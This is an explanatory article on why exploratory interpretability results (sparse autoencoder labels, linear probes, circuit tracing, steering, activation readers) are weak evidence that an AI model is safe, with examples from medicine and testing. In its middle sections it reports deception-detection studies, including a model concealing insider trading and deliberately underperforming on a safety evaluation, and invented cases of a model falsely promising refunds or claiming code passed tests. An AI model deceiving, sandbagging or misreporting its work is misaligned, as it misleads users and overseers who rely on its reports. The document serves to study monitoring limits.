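# How Exploratory Interpretability Findings Come to Be Cited as Evidence That an AI Model Is Safe

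## Exploratory findings, assurance and context of use

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does by examining its internal workings. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, turns text into long lists of numbers called activations and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to produce the next word. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numerical weights used in this arithmetic, so the model comes with no explanation of what each part does. Researchers therefore build tools that search the activations for patterns, such as one that appears whenever the text is about legal contracts, and then try to determine whether the pattern is related to how the model behaves. They call this white-box analysis, as opposed to black-box tests, which look only at the model's outputs.

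Most interpretability tools were developed to help researchers decide what to look at next. People sometimes also cite the results as evidence that a model is safe to release or isn't deceiving anyone, which is a much more demanding use. A tool that misleads half the time can still help a researcher find ideas, because the next experiment will rule out the bad ones, but there may be no further experiment to correct a mistaken decision to release a model.

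### Finding a hypothesis and testing one

An exploratory finding is a result that suggests a hypothesis and still needs an independent test. In a confirmatory test, researchers fix the hypothesis, the method and the pass mark before they see the data. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data*, a methods paper from psychology, treats exploration and confirmation as separate goals and holds that science needs both. It objects that psychologists often mix the two by looking through their data first, forming a hypothesis that fits what they saw, and then writing up the study without making that order clear.

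Data used to find a pattern can't also be used to test it. In an invented example, a researcher compares 1,000 internal patterns across 100 honest and 100 dishonest answers, and counts a pattern as interesting if chance alone would produce so large a difference no more than one time in 20. If none of the patterns has anything to do with honesty, about 50 will still pass (1,000 × 0.05). If the researcher then picks the best-looking of those 50 and "tests" it on the same 200 answers, it is certain to pass, because it was chosen from the patterns that had already passed on those answers. On 200 fresh answers it would have one chance in 20. Even a small search has this problem. With 20 independent patterns, all unrelated to honesty, the chance of at least one false hit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

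*Measuring transparency in the social sciences* calls this circular logic and uses the standard nickname, HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments* also warns biologists that the practice violates the assumptions behind the statistics and can produce false positives.

Methodologists disagree about how to fix this problem. Reformers in psychology favour preregistration, where researchers record their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect or look at the data. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that preregistration isn't necessary for valid statistical inference and can even harm it. *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* notes that people often confuse stating a hypothesis in advance with planning an analysis in advance. These are fair points, but they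 don't help the researcher with the 1,000 patterns. Fresh data or a correction for the size of the search would help. A public plan mainly helps show outsiders that the test was independent of the search.

When interpretability researchers name a pattern they have found, the name can make a hypothesis about the pattern look like a fact. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to treat even their choice of what to study (a single neuron, a feature, a circuit of several components) as a hypothesis. It also distinguishes between information that an observer can read from a model's activations and information that the model uses. Language models, for instance, can encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. If disabling a component changes the model's behaviour, researchers have learned that the component matters,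 but not necessarily what it does. So finding a pattern that appears when a model lies doesn't establish whether the model uses the pattern in lying or, if it does, for what.

### Assurance and the documents that carry it

Assurance is justified confidence, given to a decision-maker, that a system has a stated safety property. The property has to be stated because nobody can check whether a system is simply "safe". A test could, for example, provide evidence on whether a system gives false reports about its own work when running as a coding assistant.

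In *Interpretability requirements*, a guidance page from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, Ward calls interpretability one way to provide assurance that a system will be sufficiently safe. Ward's list of possible benefits includes finding a model's weaknesses, understanding accidents after they happen, and predicting future behaviour to avoid harmful decisions. For the first two, a plausible but unconfirmed finding is already useful, because an engineer can investigate it. Predicting how a model will behave when other people use it requires a tool with a known error rate. Because Ward lists these benefits together, readers could take a tool's success at one as evidence that it can provide another.

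Assurance about AI models comes mostly in documents. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The format originated in industries such as nuclear power and rail. The writer starts from a main claim, splits it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so that critics can look for weak points. A system card is a looser document in which a developer reports tests of a model at its release. The tests need not add up to a single argument. In a risk report, a developer combines evidence into a judgement of how much risk the model poses.

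An exploratory finding can appear in a system card simply as a description of something the researchers saw, but the same sentence in a safety case or a risk report is used to support a conclusion. The boundary isn't clean, because a system card is published with the model, and a reader can reasonably take its contents as part of the developer's reasons for thinking the release was acceptable.

### Context of use

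Medicine has a vocabulary for tying a measurement to its purpose. Companies develop drugs using biomarkers, which are measured characteristics, such as the level of a protein in the blood, that indicate a biological process or a response to treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants to know exactly what each biomarker is for. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a shared glossary, defines context of use as a statement that "fully and clearly describes" how people will use a medical product development tool and the purpose of that use in developing or reviewing a regulated product.

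Context-of-use statements are short and quite narrow. FDA's *Context of Use* page gives the formula as a category of biomarker followed by a use in drug development. One of its examples is a safety biomarker for detecting acute drug-induced changes to the kidney tubules of male rats, a use that does not extend to female rats or to people. In another example, from FDA's *Context of Use Transcript*, the agency accepts total kidney volume, together with a patient's age and a measure of kidney function, as a way to choose participants for trials of treatments for an inherited kidney disease. Using kidney volume to judge whether the drug works would be a different use and would need its own justification.

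According to the same talk, a sponsor writing the statement should consider, among other things, the decision or action based on the biomarker, because the context of use determines the level of evidence the agency needs. A sponsor with little data can ask for a "limited" context first, and for an "expanded" one once there is more evidence. The FDA tells applicants to name one patient population and one disease state, and lists statements written to fit various populations and diseases as a deficiency.

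When applied to AI, a context of use specifies the question a measurement should be used to answer, the setting for that use, and the decision it may inform.

Educational testing has a parallel principle, best known from the work of Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argued that validity belongs to the meaning people give test scores and the actions they base on that meaning, and "is not a property of the test or assessment as such". Whether either holds up with other people or in other settings is an empirical question, and he thought it would always be one. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, Messick (1990) also called validity a matter of degree.

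The testing profession has turned this into rules. The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014 edition) gives the example of a mathematics test. Evidence that its scores place students in the right course doesn't justify using them to evaluate teachers. A user who wants to interpret scores in a way that hasn't been validated must justify the new interpretation and, if necessary, collect new evidence.

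Messick used "score" very broadly to mean any summary of observed regularities, including attributes of objects as well as people, so applying the principle to activations in a neural network isn't much of a stretch. Some theorists object that the definition conflates what a score means with whether a given use of it is justified. Both questions matter here because a problem can arise with either one alone.

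AI researchers have begun to write such limits into their own work. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, presents an 18-item benchmark on how models handle ambiguous instructions. The benchmark tests outputs and doesn't look inside the model. Reynolds offers it for diagnosing test items, scoring rules and named model configurations in controlled evaluations, and writes that the evidence doesn't support certifying a model for deployment or ranking vendors. Either would be a new use that requires its own evidence.

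### Context-of-use creep

Context-of-use creep happens when people reuse a result for a question, setting or decision that nobody tested the tool for, even if the other two are unchanged.

In an invented example, a team reading Model A's customer-service conversations finds a feature (a direction in the activations, picked out by an auxiliary network) that is active in a few conversations where the model promised refunds its instructions ruled out. The team labels the feature "deception" and reads the conversations where it is active first. The team then tests the feature on 500 more conversations of the same kind and finds it inactive in all of them, so it simply reads a different batch first. The team's question was what might be happening, the setting was Model A talking to customers, and the decision was what to read next.

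Now a colleague looks at the same 500 conversations and concludes that Model A deceived nobody in them. The model and the inputs are the same, and so far the answer affects only what the team reads, but the question has changed from "what might be happening?" to "is anything bad happening?" A feature that catches one lie in ten is still useful for finding a lie to study. It is close to useless for the colleague's purpose. An inactive feature is evidence that there was no lie only if it would probably have been active had there been one, and the team never measured how often it misses lies.

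The setting can also change while the question stays the same. A second team trains Model A further to write software, and uses the old feature to choose which coding sessions to read. The extra training may have changed what that direction in the activations represents. A false claim that a program passed its tests also may not resemble a false promise of a refund, either in the text or in the model's activations. The feature may still work well on code, but the team can't tell from the customer-service conversations.

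A change in the decision that a finding informs is the easiest change to miss, because every technical detail can stay the same. Model A is about to go on sale as a customer-service assistant. The release committee asks the same question as the researchers did, which is which conversations might deserve a closer look. The feature flagged none, so the committee approves the release without further checks. Missing a lie would waste an afternoon of the researchers' time, but in a released product it would lose customers money. By the FDA's reasoning, the release decision therefore needs much better evidence than the researchers' search did, but the committee has only the same evidence.

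In practice, the question, the setting and the decision would tend to change together. Suppose the developer of the coding model writes in its release document that a deception feature "did not activate during testing", and offers this as a reason to trust the model. The sentence would still be true, even though all three had changed.

This is what separates creep from overclaiming, which exaggerates a result within its original use. The first team would be overclaiming if it wrote that its feature "reliably finds" false refund promises when it had found four out of eleven. A reader could catch that by comparing the sentence with the data. The same check doesn't catch creep, because the sentence and the data agree, so the reader also has to ask what the tool was tested for.

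Researchers can legitimately reuse results, and science would be very slow if they couldn't. The developer of the coding model could plant known lies in coding sessions, count how many the feature detects, and report that number when citing the feature. R&D World, a trade publication, describes a similar arrangement for biomarkers, in which exploratory teams may postpone some of the robustness testing as long as they state the limits and keep later claims within them.

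### The nearest established terms

"Context-of-use creep" is a descriptive phrase that no field uses as a technical term. Medicine has "indication creep", where an indication is a condition that doctors use a treatment for. Riggs and Ubel (2015), in *The role of professional societies in limiting indication creep*, define it as the spread of interventions from the patient groups in which they have proven benefits to broader groups in which nobody has tested them, and give the example of cooling the body after cardiac arrest. Djulbegovic and Paul (2011) had already used the term, next to "prevention creep", in the subtitle of *From Efficacy to Effectiveness in the Face of Uncertainty*. Hébert, writing as editor-in-chief of a Canadian medical journal, complained of a "scientifically unsound creep of prescribing indications", but granted that a doctor who knows the evidence may sometimes be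 right to prescribe a drug outside its approved uses. The analogy fits the change of setting well, but indication creep is about treatments and has no counterpart to a measurement that is first used to answer one question and later used to answer another.

"Concept creep", a term from psychology, is the widening of a word's meaning. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* distinguishes widening to milder cases from widening to new kinds of case. If researchers began to call flattery and tactful omission "deception", that would be concept creep. The term fits the example above less well than it seems to, because there the label stays the same and people rely on it for more.

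The best match is evidence drift, a recent concept that is not yet well established. Baghdadi (2026), in *Evidence Drift and Causal Maturation Drift in Pediatric Health Research*, defines it as the movement of a finding toward a stronger or different claim "without an adequate evidentiary bridge". He distinguishes it from spin, the favourable framing of results within a report, and notes that it can happen to a rigorous study. The forms he lists include transferring findings from one population or setting to another without support, and inflating a narrow endpoint into a claim of general benefit. The second is close to the change of question. The release committee fits less well, because it can go wrong by acting on the original claim without strengthening it. Baghdadi is a single independent researcher who presents the concept as a proposal that others still have to validate, and he says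 its use outside child health also needs testing.

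## What the common interpretability tools have been tested for

Interpretability researchers work mostly with five kinds of tool: sparse autoencoders, linear probes, circuit tracing, steering, and methods that describe activations in words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys all five and proposes a single framework for evaluating claims made with them. For now, each tool has its own customary tests, which measure quite different things.

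All five tools work on a model's activations. Each layer produces a list of activations, called the activation vector x, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, x has 2,304 entries.

### Sparse autoencoder features with automatic labels

A single entry of x is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is that a model stores more concepts than x has entries by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to recover those directions. It rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries of up to 34 million directions for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's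 production models.

In their version, the strength of feature i is

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

and the autoencoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where dᵢ is the feature's direction and c is a constant. Training adjusts w, b, c and d to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term measures whether the features are meaningful or what the model later does with x.

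A language model then labels each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and writing a short description. To score the description, researchers give it to a language model along with new passages and ask which of them activate the feature. A typical test uses 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't, and the score is the share of correct answers.

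A feature can do well on this test and still miss most examples of the concept it's named after. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" is active on only one kind of lie. The 50 activating passages all contain that kind, so the label fits them. If 1% of random passages contain a lie, the 50 random passages in the test will usually contain one lie or none, so the lies that the feature misses hardly affect its score.

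Templeton and colleagues tried to show that, for the features they examined closely, the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour to match. To test the first claim, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text fitted the feature's label on a scale from 0 to 3. Neither claim covers how often the feature stays inactive when the concept is present. Their dictionaries also contained features related to lying and power-seeking, but they warned readers not to read much into that, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. *EIS XIII*, a critique from the same period, called the work useful for science but said it didn't yet show that autoencoders were competitive for diagnosing and debugging models.

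Labels can score highly even when the model is untrained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, which produced networks that had learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on the original and randomised networks, drew 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a language model label them. To test a label, they marked some tokens in a passage and asked the language model whether the marked tokens fit the label. They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

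On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which every token entered the network as fresh random noise. Those scores stayed near 0.5, so it's possible to fail the test. The randomised versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap was narrower in larger models.

This is probably because a random network still passes along which word it received. An autoencoder can find a direction that is active only on the word "small", which is easy to label. Sometimes the label makes the feature sound much more sophisticated than it is. The top examples for one feature from a randomised network included mentions of Tony Stark, Starkville and a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions, but its automatic label referred to "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

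Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate a feature, and this did distinguish trained networks from randomised ones. Features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained networks, but not in those of randomised ones. So a trained model's features may be good, but the usual score can't establish that.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests autoencoders in two other ways. The first test used artificial activation vectors built from 3,200 known directions, so that the researchers could count how many an autoencoder recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, though they accounted for about 71% of the variance in the vectors. The fourth design recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered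 directions were common ones. This bias is a problem for safety work, because the behaviours people worry about are presumably rare in the text researchers use to train autoencoders.

They then trained autoencoders on real activations with part of the autoencoder itself randomised. In their main comparison, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether single features track known concepts, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72.

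The version that did best was largely but not completely random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. A direction of length 1 that has 0.8 of its length along the starting point can still have 0.6 at right angles to it, and that part can be set by training. In one comparison, a fully trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variance, while versions with completely frozen directions or completely frozen encoders explained only 58% and 60%. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. So training does matter, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders rather than a verdict on the method. But a score of 0.90 can't be much evidence that the model uses a feature when a largely random dictionary scores nearly as high.

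### Linear probes

A probe starts from labelled examples. Researchers run, say, harmful and harmless requests through a model, record the activations, and fit the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here p is the estimated probability that the request is harmful. Training sets the direction w and the constant b so that p is near 1 for the harmful examples and near 0 for the rest. The researchers then choose a threshold and flag requests that score above it. A conversation has many tokens, so they also need a rule for combining the values of p across tokens, such as taking the highest.

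Researchers train a probe on labeled examples, so they can count its misses and false alarms on examples they held back from training. This makes a probe a much more natural detector than an autoencoder feature. But the error rates only describe material like the test set, so a good test set has to differ from the training data in the ways that real use will.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such a test in 2025. They had put a lot of work into autoencoders and wanted to know whether these were useful for a task that people would care about anyway. They chose detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests wrapped in jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training). They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training and harmless requests that looked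 harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples, and classifiers that used autoencoder features did worse. The team had expected that the features might do better on those examples, since a few meaningful features should be less likely than a probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A classifier that used a single feature couldn't even fit the training examples. With about 20 features it could fit them, and it worked on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probes.

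They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ instead of on x, and these probes did significantly worse on the unfamiliar set. This suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the information about harmful intent. If so, examining its features could not recover that information.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of probing tasks, though the two teams shared members. In a post about the same work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that probes built on autoencoder features don't consistently beat simpler baselines under difficult conditions. They add that better reconstruction may not mean better results on tasks people care about.

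DeepMind's project did find one use for the features. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, and the team used the features to discover that the two sets also differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended with a bracket. The team could confirm this by looking at the prompts, and then cleaned the data. Smith and colleagues still consider autoencoders useful for this kind of exploratory debugging, even though they gave autoencoder research a lower priority. They concede that they might have found the bracket difference without autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simple methods.

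A probe trained on the uncleaned data could have gone wrong by learning to detect the brackets. Its test results would still have looked excellent, because new examples from the same two datasets would have had the same brackets.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has tested whether probes can detect deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using simple training sets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest, and another used short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, including some where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Their probe reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that falsely flagged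 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

Those strong results are evidence about detection rather than search. The team still judged the performance too weak to be a robust defence against deception. A 1% false alarm rate means 10,000 false alarms per million ordinary responses. The results also come from one model and from scenarios where the researchers could tell which responses were deceptive. Finding such scenarios is the hard part of testing any deception detector.

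### Circuit tracing

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that supposedly carries out a task. One well-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model has to predict "Mary". The published circuit for this task has 963 connections.

To find a circuit, researchers choose a task, collect prompts for it, and use an algorithm to estimate which connections matter. To check the result, they run the model with only the circuit intact. They replace everything that the rest of the model would have sent to it, either with activations from another prompt (called resampling), with averages, or with zeros. If the output hardly changes, they call the circuit faithful. One common score is

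F(S) = −average of D(p_M ‖ p_S)

where p_M is the full model's probability distribution over answers and p_S is the distribution with only circuit S intact. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart, so the best possible score is zero.

Researchers use this score to choose between circuits, assuming that better circuits score higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on fourteen tasks, four from small pretrained language models and ten from artificial networks whose mechanism was known in advance. They compared only circuits of equal size, since a bigger circuit would naturally preserve more behaviour. For most tasks, they called a circuit better if it matched the full model's answer more often on 100 unseen prompts.

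They ran four automatic discovery methods on the four language-model tasks and scored the resulting circuits by resampling. The worse circuit got the higher score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In those pairs, it gave the model's answer only about one to two percentage points less often, on average, than the better circuit. With 100 prompts, each run three times, one point can be three changed answers out of 300, so two noisy measurements of such similar circuits will often disagree.

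Some cases were less close. When the researchers made circuits by swapping connections in and out of published ones, the score with resampling misranked 2,879 pairs on the language-model tasks, and 333 of those involved a loss of at least five points. The choice of replacement mattered even more. On a task where the model has to complete a range of years with a later year, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zeros, which is slightly worse than chance. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit was about 26 points worse on average.

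Some of that difference may arise because Geng and colleagues measured each circuit's behaviour under resampling, while the score replaces values with zeros. This is also a problem for anyone reading a faithfulness score, because the same circuits can rank differently depending on the replacement method, which has little to do with the question being asked.

The proposed explanation is that replacing a circuit's surroundings changes its inputs, so a circuit can score well because it copes with unusual inputs. To test this, Geng and colleagues picked 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's original signals, with up to 50 attempts per pair. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that made the better circuit rank higher and also worked on unseen prompts. They caution that the restored signals may give a circuit information it wouldn't have computed itself. They also note that a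 circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses, so their experiment shows a failure to rank circuits by behaviour but doesn't identify the true circuit.

The published circuits differed a lot on the same measure. The one for predicting names gave the model's answer 99% of the time, while one for completing Python documentation did so 34% of the time. Both circuits come from models that are tiny by current standards. A newer approach, which these experiments didn't include, traces circuits in a more readable replacement for parts of the model. This raises the further question of whether the replacement computes things in the same way as the original. For now, faithfulness tests support using a circuit as a proposal about which components matter for a narrow task, but not drawing conclusions about what determines whether a large model answers honestly.

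### Steering

In steering, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see what happens to its output. The simplest version is

x′ = x + αv

where v is a direction and α sets how hard to push. The direction can come from an autoencoder, from a probe, or from the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Researchers can also remove a direction instead of adding it. What comes out is ordinary text, and they check whether it has changed in the way that the label on v predicts.

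Templeton and colleagues report that their features passed this kind of test, including features labelled as deception and power-seeking. Google DeepMind's 2024 *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reports that a single autoencoder feature steered an older model, GPT-2 XL, towards anger better than an existing method did, but that the results for steering it towards weddings were mixed.

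Steering evidence is better in one respect than a list of passages that activate a feature, because the researchers changed something and observed an effect. It supports the claim that a direction can influence the output, but does not by itself establish the stronger causal claim that the model uses that direction without steering. A large steering strength α can also produce activations that the model would never reach on its own, and its behaviour under those conditions may be weak evidence about its normal behaviour.

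Korznikov and colleagues ran a standard editing test on the frozen autoencoders. In this test, researchers change one fact about a subject and try to leave the others alone. For example, they try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.73, and the fully trained ones scored 0.72. Even autoencoders with directions fixed entirely at random scored 0.57 to 0.62. So a successful edit isn't good evidence that an autoencoder's dictionary contains the model's real concepts.

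People who care about safety will often want to use steering in reverse, suppressing a direction to see whether a bad behaviour goes away. Suppose a team removes a "deception" direction and the model stops lying on the test prompts. This result can help the team decide where to look next. But the model may have other ways to produce the same lie, and it may use them on prompts outside the test. To rule that out, the team would have to test the steered model on prompts chosen to bring the lying back.

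### Descriptions of activations in words

A newer group of methods turns activations directly into text. The simplest, the logit lens, takes an activation from the middle of the model and applies the calculation that normally follows the last layer, which gives a list of likely next words. With Patchscopes, researchers copy an activation into the model while it processes a different prompt, such as one asking for a description, and let the model continue from there. With LatentQA, they train a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them. A user could ask whether the model that produced the activations was trying to mislead someone and get a written answer.

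Researchers can validate a tool that reads a model's activations by giving it activations from prompts whose contents they know and counting the correct answers. This test shows only that the tool can recover information about the prompt. In a hypothetical example, a developer tells a model to sell a used car and to avoid mentioning its faulty brakes. The tool examines the activations and reports that the speaker is hiding a defect. Anyone could have learned this from the prompt, so the report doesn't show that the tool can detect a hidden intention. To support a safety claim, the tool would have to report things that aren't in the text, such as a plan that the model formed by itself.

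Two controls would help. Researchers could give another language model the text without the activations and see whether it answers just as well. They could also repeat Heap and colleagues' experiment by giving a reader activations from a randomised network. Because a reader is trained to answer questions, it will produce an answer for any vector, and this control would show whether its answers sound just as confident when there is nothing to find.

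Fluent answers make the problem worse because a complete sentence reads like testimony. With a feature label, a user can see that it is a short summary of some examples and can check those examples. Barez and colleagues treat validating models' reports about themselves as a separate problem, and descriptions of activations deserve the same caution. At present, these descriptions are best used as suggestions for researchers to check by other means.

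### Search and detection

The tests above mostly show that a tool is good for search, where a researcher checks each lead. Suppose ten of 100 conversations contain a lie, and a tool flags 20 conversations, four of which contain one. A researcher who reads those 20 wastes some time on 16 of them but finds four lies to study, twice as many as 20 random conversations would contain on average. Someone who wants assurance cares about the 80 conversations the tool didn't flag, which contain the other six lies and which nobody will read.

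Of the five tools, only probes are routinely tested for how many cases they miss, and even those results apply only to the test set. The tests missing for the other four are not especially unusual, but they require known examples of the behaviour in the model that the claim is about.

| Tool | Use that its tests support | Test still missing before a safety claim could rest on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features with automatic labels | Finding passages and hypotheses to check; debugging datasets, as Smith and colleagues did | How often the feature is active on known cases of the behaviour, in the model and setting concerned, compared with a simple probe |
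| Linear probes | Detecting a labelled property in material similar to the test set | Misses and false alarms on deception that nobody instructed or staged, in the model concerned |
| Circuit tracing | Proposing which components matter for a narrow task | Whether the circuit keeps its ranking under different replacements, and whether it predicts a large model's behaviour on new kinds of prompt |
| Steering | Showing that a direction can change the output | Whether the model uses the direction without being steered, and whether the behaviour can return by another route after suppression |
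| Descriptions of activations in words | Suggesting what to investigate | Accuracy on facts that are absent from the text, compared with a reader that sees only the text and with activations from a randomised network |

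## How wording outgrows the evidence in research papers

Researchers can overstate a finding when they first describe it, before anyone outside the field has read about it. Common verbs in interpretability, such as "encodes", "represents" and "controls", can imply more than the experiment tested.

### Three levels of causal claim

In *Position*, a paper on causal language in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims into three levels, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A claim of association is that A and B go together, and a claim of intervention is that changing A changes B. A counterfactual claim is that, in a particular case, B would have been different if A had been different. Evidence for a claim at one level isn't enough for a claim at the next level.

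Their running example is refusal, where a model declines a request. Let y be the response (refuse or comply) and h the activations at some layer.

For association, researchers note which prompts the model refuses and check whether the activations predict the refusals:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. They can't yet say that the model represents refusal there, or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer may respond to something else, such as the mention of a weapon, that affects both this layer's activations and the refusal. The probe could then predict refusals very well even if this layer has no part in producing them.

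For intervention, they replace the activations with a chosen value h̃, let the rest of the computation run as usual, and check whether the refusal rate changes:

p(y | do(h := h̃)) ≠ p(y)

The "do" marks a value that the researchers set rather than observed. If the rate changes, they can say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They can't say that the result will hold for new jailbreaks, or that this is *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the model may also be able to produce refusals.

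After a single jailbreak prompt gets a model to comply with a harmful request, researchers might ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. An answer supports a claim about that one run. To extend that claim to other prompts, they would need an account of how the model's parts work together.

The third level, counterfactual claims, should be easier to reach in AI than in medicine. A doctor can't give a patient a drug and also see what would have happened without it, but a researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with one activation changed. Joshi and colleagues still place activation patching (copying activations from one run into another) at the second level, because a counterfactual claim must also specify what else stays fixed. They leave open when the second and third levels coincide.

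Evidence at the right level can still fit several explanations. If the honest answers in a dataset are also more formal, an "honesty" feature may track formality instead. Similarly, a probe trained on Google DeepMind's uncleaned data could have learned to detect brackets.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing a few of the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, which makes the phrase "the circuit" hard to defend. The paper's method deletes examples at random, reruns the search on each reduced dataset, and keeps only the components that turn up consistently. This guarantees, at a stated level of confidence, that those components would survive a limited number of changes to the dataset. In one image model, a circuit for recognising crocodiles no longer included neurons that responded to birds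 after the method was applied. The guarantee doesn't rule out a second circuit that does the same job.

### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often papers claim more than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026, including conference papers, workshop papers and preprints. They chose the papers to cover the main types of method but didn't use a formal sampling scheme, and they haven't published the list.

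Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model, did most of the reading. For each paper, it copied out the claims and assigned one level to the method and another to the wording. Probing counts as level 1, and patching or steering as level 2. In the wording, "predicts" is level 1, "mediates" is level 2, and "encodes", "represents" or "the circuit" is level 3. The gap is the level of the wording minus the level of the method, or zero if the wording is weaker. If a team trains a probe and then writes that the model "encodes" grammar, the gap is two.

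Level 3 is wider here than in Pearl's scheme. It includes claims that a mechanism is unique or necessary, and "the model encodes grammar" isn't obviously a claim about what would have happened in a particular case. So some of the gaps depend on how the researchers extended the scheme.

Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) were worded more strongly than their evidence supported. In 76 of them the wording was one level too strong, typically because the researchers had patched activations and then described the result as "the circuit". In the other 23 it was two levels too strong.

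| Type of paper | Papers | Average share of claims with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 16 | 64% |
| Knowledge localisation (where a model stores facts) | 3 | 50% |
| Other | 19 | 47% |
| Evaluation and benchmarks | 5 | 45% |
| Applied and production | 7 | 35% |

Some of these groups are tiny, but the low rate for applied papers makes sense. Their authors tend to report how well a probe performed and have less reason to describe what goes on inside the model.

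The gaps were about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain them. Claude scored "may encode" the same as "encodes", but this made little difference because it noted an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims. A qualification elsewhere in the paper didn't lower the score. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that came only from "the" or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47%.

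The choice of annotator affects the result much more. Seven AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5, classified the same claims using the same instructions. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method, above the 0.6 threshold they had set in advance, but only 0.56 for the level of the wording. All seven models agreed on the wording for 34% of claims. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% according to DeepSeek V3 to 66% according to Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in 42% of claims when working from a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in the original, more interactive sessions.

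"About half" is therefore one estimate in a range from a third to two thirds. The published confidence interval of 44–63% accounts for the sampling of papers but not for differences between annotators. Even if the models agreed, they could all be wrong, because they were all trained on text that includes this literature and may share its habits. People only defined the levels, reviewed the worked examples that the models followed, and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Of those claims, 84% needed no correction, and most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared.

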